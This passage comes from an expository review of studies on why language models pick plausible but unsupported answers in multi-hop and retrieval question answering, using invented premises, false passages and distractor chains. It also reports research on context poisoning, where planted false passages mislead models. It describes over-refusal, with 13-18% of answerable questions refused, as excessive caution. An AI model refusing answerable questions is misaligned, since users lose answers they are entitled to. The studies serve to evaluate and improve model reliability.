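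Banerjee and colleagues warn that this comparison favours the longer input, because the experimenters had already narrowed 609 articles down to a couple of dozen. With only 50 questions, a score of 86% is also uncertain by about ten points either way. Their results also show that models make mistakes when they have the evidence. With 200 passages, the search found all the gold facts for 90% of the questions, but the three models answered only 66% to 76% correctly.

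A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the evidence. When GPT-5 got only four passages, it answered 58% of the questions correctly, although the passages contained all the gold facts for just 14%. At least 44 points of its score must have come from partial evidence, prior knowledge or guessing. These can also raise a score when the evidence is complete.

The errors also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Given the same articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 68% of the news questions correctly when it had to give only an answer, and 82% when it also had to cite the supporting lines. The effect varies by model, since GPT-5 gained four percentage points with the citation request and Gemini 3 Flash lost two. Sonnet's gain amounts to seven answers out of 50.

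Accuracy with only the gold evidence isn't necessarily a ceiling. Nahid and Rafiei list a result of 57.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA for IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching. That is close to GPT-4o's 61.4% with the gold evidence, even though IRCoT had to find its own. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but working through a question one link at a time may make up for some missed evidence.

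Banerjee and colleagues also built a much simpler test from made-up facts. The input includes one line about Himalaya Inc. launching a wearable device called FitBand and another about Himalaya Inc. being based in Mumbai. The model must name the wearable launched by a company based in Mumbai. As in the contract item, this requires joining two facts through something they share. With inputs of 10,000 characters, each leading model in the test gave the right answer and cited both lines in at least 98 of 100 trials. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered correctly at least 98% of the time with inputs of up to a million characters.

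These models can combine two plain facts. But the test has only ten pairs of facts, no answer options, and no other line that looks like a plausible answer. It shows that a model can work out the right reason for the Halden cancellation, but not whether it would still choose that reason from a list that included a more typical one.

Other models fail even without such a temptation. In a harder version, Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts in text from books, for example that a certain character is vegan and that brandade is a fish dish, and then asked which character can't eat brandade. Among the open-weight models, all given both facts, GLM-5.2 answered 79% of such questions correctly, gpt-oss-120b 28% and the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 12%.

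In a test of some more recent models on research papers, the input contained 11 papers, always including the right one. On 38 answerable questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70, as graded by a model. With passages from the best search method instead, they scored 0.54 and 0.57. Even with all 11 papers in the input, refusals made up 13% to 18% of responses to answerable questions across the five models tested. A good part of the shortfall was therefore excessive caution, which is the opposite of accepting an invented detail. Newer models may make fewer errors of both kinds.

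### From remaining errors to plausible inventions

Someone who learns that a model failed 22% of multi-hop questions with the gold evidence in front of it might conclude that it falls for plausible inventions. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The evidence was complete.
2. The model could read it.
3. The answer key and the grading were right.
4. The model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.
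5. Its wrong answers favoured invented details over other mistakes.

It is most doubtful that the evidence is complete in MuSiQue, the collection on which GPT-4o did worst. Joren and colleagues rated over half of its contexts insufficient. If that rating is even roughly right, gaps in the official evidence could explain many of GPT-4o's failures there. SMMBench is less likely to have such gaps because GPT-4.1 had to confirm that the evidence settled each answer. That filter probably also made the test easier, since it would have removed sound questions that GPT-4.1 couldn't follow.

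Complete evidence can still be hard to read. SMMBench questions come with an average of about one image and one document item as well as text, and a model that misreads a chart may choose a wrong option even if that option isn't especially misleading. In the question about John Cena, the messages around the picture don't name the man in it, so the model has to recognise him before it can use the written evidence. Text can also be unclear out of context. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, annotators marked individual sentences as evidence, and a sentence without its paragraph may contain a pronoun but not the name it refers to.

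Faulty questions could account for a fair number of the errors in SMMBench. Two experts reviewed a tenth of the questions, and 3.7% of those failed the review. If that rate holds for the whole test and the model got every faulty question wrong, faulty questions would explain about a third of its multiple-choice errors. They could explain every error on preference questions, since the model got only 3.0% of those wrong.

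Exact matching probably counts some correct answers as errors because their wording differs slightly from the reference. With the gold evidence, GPT-4o matched the HotpotQA reference answer exactly 64.8% of the time, but scored 77.8% on a measure that gives credit for shared words.

The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Complete evidence | Easy to read | Reliable key and grading | Wrong answers separated from refusals | Invented details compared with other mistakes |
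|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, multiple choice, gold evidence alone | Yes, according to GPT-4.1 | Partly, because of images and charts | Mostly | No | No |
| Nahid and Rafiei, gold evidence alone | Doubtful for MuSiQue | Mostly | Partly, because of exact matching | No | No |
| Long and colleagues, gold evidence alone | Probably | Yes | Partly, because graders disagree | No | No |
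| Banerjee and colleagues, news articles among 20 others | Yes, according to the annotations | Partly, because of the length | Partly, because of text matching | No | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, made-up facts in short inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly any errors | Hardly any errors |

Only one experiment clearly meets the first three premises, and it produced hardly any errors. None of the others compares invented details with other mistakes, so their error rates could result from very different kinds of behaviour.

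A model that works out the answer to 70.2% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest would score 77.7% (0.702 + 0.298 / 4), because a quarter of its guesses would be right. This matches the SMMBench result for multi-hop questions, though such a model has no special weakness for any distractor. Another model could get the same score by never guessing at random but accepting a plausible invention in the other 22.3% of cases. The first model would spread its errors evenly, picking each of the three wrong options about 7.4% of the time. To tell the two patterns apart on the contract item, one would have to count how often a model with both documents chooses option B, and how often it chooses C or D.

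## Having enough to answer versus having support for the answer

Missing evidence doesn't explain why a model chooses option B after reading both the letter and the memo. One hypothesis is that models check whether they have enough information to produce an answer more reliably than they check whether the evidence supports that answer. The experiments behind this hypothesis put the unsupported statement in a question, a passage or a partial solution, not in an answer option.

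### Usable and supported answers

Information is usable if a model can go on and produce an answer with it, whether or not the evidence supports it. The two properties come apart in the contract item, which asks for both a contract and a reason:

| Answer | Covers both parts of the question | Supported by the letter and memo |
|---|---|---|
| "The Halden contract" | No | Yes |
| A. Halden, lapsed certificate | Yes | Yes |
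| B. Halden, price rise | Yes | No |
| C. Orrin, lapsed certificate | Yes | No |
| D. Orrin, price rise | Yes | No |

A model that checked only for completeness would reject the bare name and accept option B. But it would accept C and D just as readily, so completeness alone can't explain why a half-right distractor would be especially tempting. The hypothesis also requires that the model matches the name to the letter but doesn't check the reason against the memo.

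### The invented price

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested the hypothesis by adding made-up premises to questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Some premises were usable, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3" in a problem that mentions no price. Others were inert, such as "Given that Wendi was born in Ohio", which is just as unsupported but doesn't help with the calculation. Each premise was about either a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentions. Four models each answered 150 items for each of the four resulting combinations.

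Madiraju counted how often a model flagged the question, by stating that the information given could not settle it, and how often it committed to an answer. A response could do both, or neither. When the premise concerned a person in the problem, the results were:

| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Committed, inert premise | Committed, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
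| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

In every combination, a usable premise lowered flagging, by 8 to 30 percentage points, and raised commitment, by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, though the largest model also ran in a compressed form on different software.

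In one item, Jones has 14 objects, and the question asks for the total in dollars. Given the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. Given the premise that Jones sells each object for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42 without comment. The model could evidently notice that the problem gave no price, but it mentioned this only when the missing price stopped the calculation.

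The effect is large, but the models still flagged 47% to 84% of the questions that had a usable premise, depending on the model and the person. Madiraju's scores rely on matching phrases in the responses. A check of 40 responses led to a correction that increased the measured effect, but a sample of that size can't rule out other scoring errors.

In a related test, Madiraju either asked for a missing fact or asserted it as a premise. The three smaller models flagged the maths problems 11 to 38 percentage points less often when Madiraju asserted the fact. With questions about written passages, Gemma-4-E2B's rate fell from 94.7% to 52.7%, while both Qwen models flagged at least 94% in both cases.

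### Wrong values and missing steps

The price was missing from the problem, so the main experiment is a test with partial evidence. In another experiment, which comes closer to full context, Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B the original problem and a partly worked solution in which one intermediate value was either missing or wrong. The model could have recalculated the value from the problem in both cases.

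| Position of the altered value | Correct final answer, value missing | Correct final answer, value wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

Near the end of a solution, the model almost always coped with a missing value, but it recovered from a wrong one only about a third of the time and flagged it in 34% of cases. This fits the hypothesis, since the model has to calculate a missing value but can carry on with a wrong one. The comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because a wrong number also makes a wrong answer more likely, and Madiraju ran it on only one small model.

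The hypothesis had less support when models judged solutions instead of producing them. Madiraju gave each judge a worked solution that either lacked a necessary step or contained an invented supporting fact, and asked whether the answer followed. The prediction that judges would be more lenient towards the invented fact failed. The three smaller judges treated the two faults almost identically, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, replied "VALID" to 148 of 150 items. Gemma-4-26B was stricter towards invented facts, rejecting 29.3% of the solutions that contained one, compared with 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of the intact solutions.

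Accepting a solution with a missing step isn't always a mistake, because a reader can often supply the step. The low rejection rates for missing steps therefore don't prove poor judgement, but they also don't support the idea that models are generally stricter about missing steps than about invented facts. Even the best judge accepted about 70% of the solutions with an invented fact.

Checks for missing information can fail badly too. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) asked models to decide whether someone was eligible or recognise that critical facts were missing. The models did reasonably well on complete cases, but almost all fell below 35% accuracy on incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in only 7% of the cases that were missing just one fact. The hypothesis can therefore be, at most, that one unreliable check is better than another.

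### Whether using the price is a mistake

Answering 42 may well be the right response. People who begin a question with "given that" are usually entitled to set its terms, and a helpful listener works out what follows. Madiraju acknowledges this, and also that the models had no instruction in the main experiment to reject premises from the question. Anyone who accepts the price can answer the question, but accepting the birthplace still leaves it unanswerable. On this reading, the models handled both premises sensibly, and no check failed.

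That reading doesn't easily explain why models, in the tests with written passages, sometimes introduced an invented premise with the words "The passage states". Someone reasoning from a premise for the sake of argument has no need to attribute it to the source. Madiraju doesn't report how often models did this.

Repeating the main experiment with one extra instruction would help decide between the readings. Models would be told to treat only the original problem as fact and to point out any premise that comes from elsewhere. If they then flagged the price as often as the birthplace, the original gap would reflect cooperation with the user. If they still flagged the birthplace more often and calculated with the price, they would be failing a check they had been asked to make. Madiraju names this experiment as one of the most important next steps. The study's only similar prompt, which told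 one small model to label each question before responding, backfired.

The scoring would also need to change. "If each one sells for $3, the total is $42" is a sound answer under either instruction, but a simple count of commitments would score it the same as a bare "42". *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has a suitable scheme for problems with missing premises. The scheme separates responses that silently invent the missing information from those that state an assumption, give a conditional answer, abstain or ask for what is missing.

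Other studies have tried similar instructions, and these usually make a large difference. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models flawed maths problems. Some problems contained contradictory statements, and others came with a mistake in a partial solution. Without prompting, the models pointed out 4.0% to 40.5% of the flaws. When told to check for errors, they pointed out 53.5% to 77.9%. o4-mini improved the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%. The models could find many flaws that they didn't normally mention, but even the best missed more than a fifth when told to check.

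In Mohammadi's study of partly covered questions, telling models to use only the reference material removed nearly all the claims about parts that the material did not cover. The remaining errors were subtler. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5", about an English test score, became "the score needed is 6.5". This answer identifies the right requirement but overstates it, much as a half-right distractor would. Nobody had offered the models the overstated version, so they can't have been deferring to the user. When a stronger model graded the answers, it found some unsupported addition in 17% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

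Explicitly banning guesses doesn't always prevent them either. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables in which one important value was marked as not supplied. The instructions prohibited assumptions, and one call to a software tool would have revealed the value. Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without the necessary evidence in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 31B never did. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, 21 answers were unsupported, but 11 of those happened to be correct, so a test that scored only correctness would have missed them.

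Cooperation with the user therefore probably explains much of Madiraju's result, but it can't explain everything in these studies. Nobody has yet compared usable and inert premises under an instruction to stick to the source, so the size of any remaining effect is unknown.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, put the false statement in a retrieved passage instead of the user's message. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters received either passages with no answer or the same kind of passages plus one edited to give a wrong answer. They were instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of the questions without the edited passage and between 13.6% and 74.3% with it, depending on the model and question set. Setiawan concludes that this kind of instruction makes a model check whether the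 context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it is about whether an answer is true rather than whether the passage supports it. The edited passage supports the wrong answer, so a careful reader who followed the instructions would give it too. The models could have recognized the error only from memory, and without any passages they answered 12% of these questions correctly. Option B is different because no document supports the price rise.

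### The framing of a falsehood

How a prompt introduces a falsehood can matter as much as what it contains. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, with 25 facts. For each fact they wrote one falsehood and framed it in five ways. One framing presupposed the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four presented it more openly, for example by citing a made-up source or claiming that everyone agreed, and then asked for the truth. The model erred on 18 of the 25 presupposed falsehoods and on between one and four under each of the other framings.

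Ignorance probably didn't cause the 18 errors, because in every one of them a reading of the model's internal state found the correct name among its ten strongest candidate words. Davide and Collovà describe the questions as identical apart from the framing, but in about three quarters of the published presupposing prompts the question is about something else. For example, the question in the London prompt is about a population, not the capital of France. The higher error rate could therefore come from the presupposition, the change of subject, or both.

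The change of subject would also explain why this result differs from Madiraju's, where asserting a fact made models less careful. Madiraju's questions required models to calculate something else from the asserted fact, whereas Davide and Collovà's open framings asked about the disputed fact itself. If this difference matters, the contract item should be one of the easier cases, because it asks for the reason that option B gets wrong. A question that asked only which contract the wholesaler had cancelled, with the price rise mentioned in an option as background, would be more likely to mislead models.

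Models are also more likely to go along with a false statement when it is worded more strongly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. The strength of the user's wording still affected them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Dubois and colleagues that models give in more as a user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction.

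Training seems to matter too. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until late 2025, when newer Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Arena also places the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models far ahead on the current version of the test, which put 100 nonsense questions to over 80 models. A plausible price rise is harder to catch than nonsense, because a model can recognise nonsense without reading any documents.

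### False answers that models resist

Chen and Liu (2026) found in *SemVerBench* that ready-made wrong answers did not easily mislead models, which suggests that models don't simply take whatever usable material they are given. The benchmark's questions ask whether a version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3", and each has a definite yes-or-no answer. For 61 hard questions, Chen and Liu added a hint beginning "I think the answer is", which was correct, uninformative or false.

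| Model | Correct answers without a hint | Change with a false hint (points) | Change with an uninformative hint (points) | Change with a correct hint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 80% | 0 | −5 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | +7 | +5 | +30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | +18 | +10 | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | +6 | +5 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | +12 | +10 | +8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | +5 | 0 | +9 |

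No model scored lower with the false hint than with no hint. GPT-5.1 improved about as much when told the wrong answer as when told the right one, perhaps because any hint made it check its work. Chen and Liu ran this experiment only once and deliberately used weak wording, so a more confident false hint might do more harm.

These questions also differ from Madiraju's in that the model can work out the answer itself, so the hint doesn't fill a gap the way Madiraju's invented price does. Usable material may therefore be tempting mainly when the model lacks information it needs. If so, the hypothesis would help explain why a model with only the letter chooses option B, but not why a model with both documents does.

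Whether an asserted answer persuades a model also depends on the question. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, repeated one answer many times after a question, without adding any evidence. The model prefers the asserted answer when it scores higher than the model's original answer. For a common type of model, and assuming an unlimited input length, they proved that the asserted answer's score minus the original answer's score approaches a fixed limit as the number of repetitions grows. If that limit is negative, further repetition will not make the model prefer the asserted answer.

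They tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions that included a multiple-choice set. Some answers changed almost at once, while others stayed the same after 1,000 repetitions. Estimates of the limit correctly predicted whether an answer would change in about 80% to 86% of cases, averaged across the models. The same invented detail could therefore mislead a model on one question and have no effect on another, and an average acceptance rate would not show this difference.

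### From premises to answer options

Applying Madiraju's findings to half-right distractors assumes that a model treats an option much as it treats a premise. One difference is that a user who writes "given that" vouches for the statement, but nobody vouches for option B. Choosing option B would therefore be better evidence of a failed check than using the $3 price is, but models might also do it much less often for the same reason.

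Choosing an option may also be more like judging a solution than writing one. Madiraju's judge models were no more lenient towards inventions than towards gaps, and the largest was considerably stricter towards inventions. Applying the maths results to multiple-choice questions would mean assuming that a model reading four options behaves like the models that answered the problems rather than the judges.

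The maths problems contained one invented price but no real one. In the contract item, option A is as complete as option B, and the memo supports A. A preference for complete answers therefore can't explain choosing B over A. The model must also treat a price rise as more typical, or choose before it has compared all the options. Changing the order of the options is an easy test of the second possibility. A model that picks the first option with the right name and some reason will choose B whenever it comes before A, while a model that checks each reason against the memo will choose A in either order.

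## Correct evidence and a false value in the same input

So far, the wholesaler's archive has not mentioned prices. Suppose a second internal memo states, wrongly, that the wholesaler ended the Halden contract on 30 June because the haulier had raised its prices, or states, correctly, that the wholesaler dropped Halden over prices in 2019. Either version gives option B some apparent support, so B no longer meets the strict definition of a half-right distractor, whose detail appears nowhere in the evidence. But the first memo is still in the input and still contradicts B. Experiments of this kind measure how well correct evidence protects a model from a false value in the same input.

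### The wrong year and the wrong amount

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared the two kinds of misleading passage using simpler facts. Each of their questions has a scope, meaning the entity, time and place it asks about. One asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on 1 January 1997 and offers $5.15, $13.50, $4.25, $5.85 and "Insufficient information". The correct answer is $4.25. Three one-sentence passages go with the question:

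| Passage | Date it gives | Wage it gives | True? | Right scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 January 1997 | $4.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Out-of-scope | 1 January 1998 | $5.15 | Yes | No |
| False | 1 January 1997 | $5.15 | No | Yes |

The out-of-scope passage and the false passage both point to the same wrong answer, $5.15 (the lure), so a difference in their effects can't come from one wrong answer being more plausible than the other. But the passages differ in both truth and scope, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

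Of the 959 questions, 400 are about state minimum wages, 367 about other facts that depend on time or place, and 192 about things that share a name, such as two Adams Townships in Ohio. Reviewers checked 150 of the questions and confirmed a fault in one. Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered with a single letter. Three of them, from the Qwen3 family, can reason at length before answering, but Wang and colleagues switched this mode off. The prompt did not tell the models how to use the passages.

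The main results cover only questions that a model answered correctly without any passage, which was between 388 and 512 questions per model. Choosing the lure on one of these means that the passage changed a correct answer. The averages across the six models were:

| Passages supplied | Correct | Lure | "Insufficient information" | Another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
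| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Out-of-scope and gold | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| False and gold | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Gold only (all 959 questions) | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

OLMo 2 13B accounts for much of the 29.3%. It chose the lure 72.8% of the time with the out-of-scope passage alone, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

The 75.4% is less alarming than it looks, because people supply documents partly in case a model's memory is wrong or out of date, and nothing in the false passage shows that it is false. In a further test, Wang and colleagues told models to rely only on passages that apply to the question, and they treated the lure as the proper response to the false passage alone. The 21.0% is harder to excuse, because the two passages contradict each other and the model's memory apparently supports the correct one. Abstaining would also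 be reasonable, but the models almost never abstained.

The last row of the table bears on the claim that half-right distractors still work when nothing is missing. With only the gold passage in the input, all three wrong wages are false values for the right state and date, and no passage mentions them. They fit the definition of a half-right distractor except that they are real wages from other years, not invented ones. These fairly small models chose a wrong value on only 1.2% of questions, so a plausible false value is not enough to mislead a model when the correct one is in the input. The answer was in a single sentence, though, so this row doesn't show what happens when a model has to combine a letter with a memo.

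### Which passage comes first

Wang and colleagues presented each pair of passages in both orders. For the out-of-scope passage, the order hardly mattered: models chose the lure 0.5% of the time when the gold passage came first and 1.4% when it came second. For the false passage, the order made a great difference:

| Model | Lure chosen, gold passage first | Lure chosen, false passage first |
|---|---|---|
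| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.2% | 30.3% |
| Average | 3.9% | 38.1% |

Swapping two sentences changed the answer to at least 34% of the questions on average. The 21.0% in the earlier table is the midpoint of two very different rates.

It is unclear whether models favor the first passage because it comes first or because it is closer to the question, since both passages came after the question and the options. Putting the passages before the question would help separate the two explanations. Either effect could cause trouble for retrieval-augmented generation, because search programs usually list passages by how well they match the question, so a false passage that matches closely may come before the correct one.

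Some of the errors may also reflect weak knowledge rather than a failure to use evidence, since a model can answer a question correctly by luck. Wang and colleagues rearranged the options twice on a sample of 200 questions. Of the questions the models had originally answered correctly without a passage, they got only 62% right in all three arrangements. A model that answered from memory on that 62% and accepted whichever passage came first on the other 38% would choose the lure 38% of the time when the false passage came first and never when the gold passage did. These rates are close to the observed 38.1% and 3.9%.

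The match may be a coincidence, because the researchers did not rearrange the options in the tests with two passages. Firm knowledge also gave only limited protection when models saw the false passage alone. On questions they answered correctly in every arrangement of the options, they still chose the lure 58% of the time.

### Noticing that a passage doesn't apply

The out-of-scope passage states its scope, so a model could reject it by comparing two dates or two place names. To test whether models can do this, Wang and colleagues showed them each passage for the 200 sampled questions and asked only whether it applied to the question. The models judged all the gold passages applicable, and also 96% of the false passages, which have the correct scope. But they judged only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages inapplicable.

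Failing to notice the mismatch explains part of the problem. On questions they could answer from memory, models given only the out-of-scope passage chose the lure 66% of the time when they had judged the passage applicable, and 20% of the time when they had judged it inapplicable. Gemma 3 12B correctly judged 194 of the 200 passages, but chose the lure on 13 of 99 questions where it had correctly rejected the passage. OLMo 2 13B did so on 38 of 61.

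Each model judged the passage in one request and answered the question in another, so it may not have made the comparison while answering. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models overlook many flaws in maths problems until told to check.

A model may also detect the mismatch but still use the passage as evidence. Minimum wages often stay the same from one year to the next, so Nebraska's wage in 1998 is some evidence of its wage in 1997. This can't be the whole explanation, because the out-of-scope passage was most misleading for things that share a name, where it should have been no evidence at all. In those cases it led to the lure 73.6% of the time. For example, one question asks for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County (2,091), and the out-of-scope passage gives the population of Adams Township in Coshocton County (790).

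### False chains of reasoning

In the contract item, the reader has to link two documents, so a misleading archive could contain a whole false chain instead of one false sentence. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, developed a way to build such chains for HotpotQA, whose questions each come with two gold paragraphs and eight others. Jiang and Bansal (2019) had earlier added paragraphs whose wording resembled the question. This fooled earlier systems trained specifically on HotpotQA, but not large language models. Llama-2-70B, for example, scored 53.9 without the extra paragraphs and 54.6 with them, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for words shared with the correct answer.

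Bhuiya and colleagues instead changed a small detail of the question and had GPT-4 write two linked paragraphs that answered the altered version. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The gold paragraphs name the arena and give its capacity. In the fake ones, the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500. A model that misses the difference between "home" and "playoff" can follow the fake paragraphs to a complete but wrong answer.

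Bhuiya and colleagues replaced some of the eight unrelated paragraphs with the fake ones, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same. They tried to ensure that the fake paragraphs did not contradict the gold paragraphs, and discarded 13 of the 232 examples they inspected because of contradictions. People in a small study had no difficulty answering correctly.

All the models did worse. GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7, Mixtral 8x7B from 68.1 to 48.4 and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. With four fake paragraphs, GPT-3.5 lost 35 points and GPT-4 lost 14. Two paragraphs that formed a chain did more harm than two unconnected ones for three of the four models that Bhuiya and colleagues compared in detail, while GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected paragraphs.

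Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) extended the method in *CRiT-QA*. They started with questions from MuSiQue and replaced the real answer at each step with a fictional one, so that a model could not answer from memory. For each step of the true chain, they then added a false chain that departs from it at that step. Every false answer is the same type of thing as the true one. If the question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, one false chain might start with a company that had some other connection to the film. Another might start with the right distributor but lead to someone who did something other than found it.

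The models were told to use only the passages. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Model | Original MuSiQue questions | With fictional facts and false chains | Of these, two-step questions | Of these, four-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 44.3% | 44.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 39.6% | 43.8% | 31.9% |
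| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 38.3% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 30.9% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 30.0% | 32.2% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 19.3% | 22.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 18.6% | 22.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7% | 16.9% | 20.9% | 7.4% |
| LongChat 13B | 18.5% | 11.1% | 13.8% | 5.9% |

Yun and colleagues also tested two models with the fictional facts but no false chains, and in both models the fictional facts caused more than half of the drop in score. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.0% to 24.8% with the fictional facts alone, then to 19.3% when the researchers added the false chains. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 59.1% to 50.9% with the fictional facts alone. The false chains lowered its score by another three to seven points, depending on which of two published scores one uses. The drop on four-step questions doesn't isolate the effect of the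 chains either, because longer questions come with more false chains but also need more steps.

It makes sense that the false chains did not do more harm, because Yun and colleagues built each one with a different relation from the true chain, so its passages need not contradict the gold evidence. These passages are more like the memo about 2019 than the memo with the wrong reason for June. Passages of that kind also did little damage in the wage questions once the gold passage was present. Yun and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers came from the end of a false chain.

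### Competition for attention

One proposed explanation for these errors is that misleading text competes with the gold passage for the model's attention. To produce each word, the model scores every earlier piece of text and converts the scores into attention weights, which add up to one and determine how much each piece contributes to that word. Because the conversion uses exponentials, text that scores only slightly below the gold passage still gets a large share of the weight, while text that scores far below it gets almost none.

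Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, worked out what this implies when a long input contains one gold passage and a lot of other text. If a proportion *p* of the other text is closely related to the question and the rest is filler, the weight on the gold passage is

*w*(*p*) = 1 / [1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*]

Here *a* is how strongly the other text would compete if it were all filler, *b* is how strongly it would compete if it were all related to the question, and *c* covers the rest of the input, such as the instructions. Because *b* is larger than *a*, the weight falls as *p* rises, and falls fastest when *p* is small.

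To estimate *a* and *b*, Gao and colleagues measured scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the few parts of each model that focus most on the gold passage. In the larger model, related text scored an average of 5.83 points higher than filler. Since *e*^5.83 is about 340, each piece of related text gets about 340 times as much weight as a piece of filler. If a tenth of the other text is related to the question, it should take about 97% of the weight that doesn't go to the gold passage or the instructions (0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9)). In a long input, the weight on the gold passage should fall to roughly a thirty-fifth of what it would be if all the other text were filler. The 97% and the thirty-fifth are calculated from the measured 5.83-point difference.

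Accuracy followed a similar pattern in some tests. With inputs of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-Next-80B answered 90% of HotpotQA questions correctly when the rest of the input was filler, a few short sentences such as "The grass is green" repeated over and over. Accuracy fell to 76% when related passages replaced a tenth of the filler, but only to 69% when they replaced all of it. When Gao and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages as filler instead, the same model scored 69% with no related passages and 69.5% when they replaced all the filler. The steep early drop therefore depends partly on how easy the filler was to ignore. On another collection, Natural Questions, most of the drop still came early, with accuracy falling from 91.5% to 82% and then to 76.5%.

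These experiments don't show that attention causes the errors. Gao and colleagues changed the conversion so that the highest scores received more of the weight, which should have favoured the gold passage, but accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained with the usual conversion, which is plausible but leaves the attention explanation unconfirmed. The related passages also contained no answer, true or false, so they differed from a memo that gives the wrong reason.

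Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, used passages that did offer a wrong answer. In one test, Gemma 3 4B had to find a secret code in a sentence hidden among 50 others. Some of the others were near-copies of that sentence with a different number. One or two near-copies did much of the damage, which seems to fit the attention account well. But if the sentences are otherwise identical, nothing shows which code is the right one, and even a perfect reader would have to guess. The last row below gives the expected result of guessing at random among the matching sentences:

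| Near-copies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, correct | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Random guess, correct | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

With only 15 trials for each number of near-copies, the two rows are hard to tell apart. The drop may therefore come from an unanswerable question rather than competition for attention. When the other sentences gave a "backup code" instead, the model could distinguish them and was right every time.

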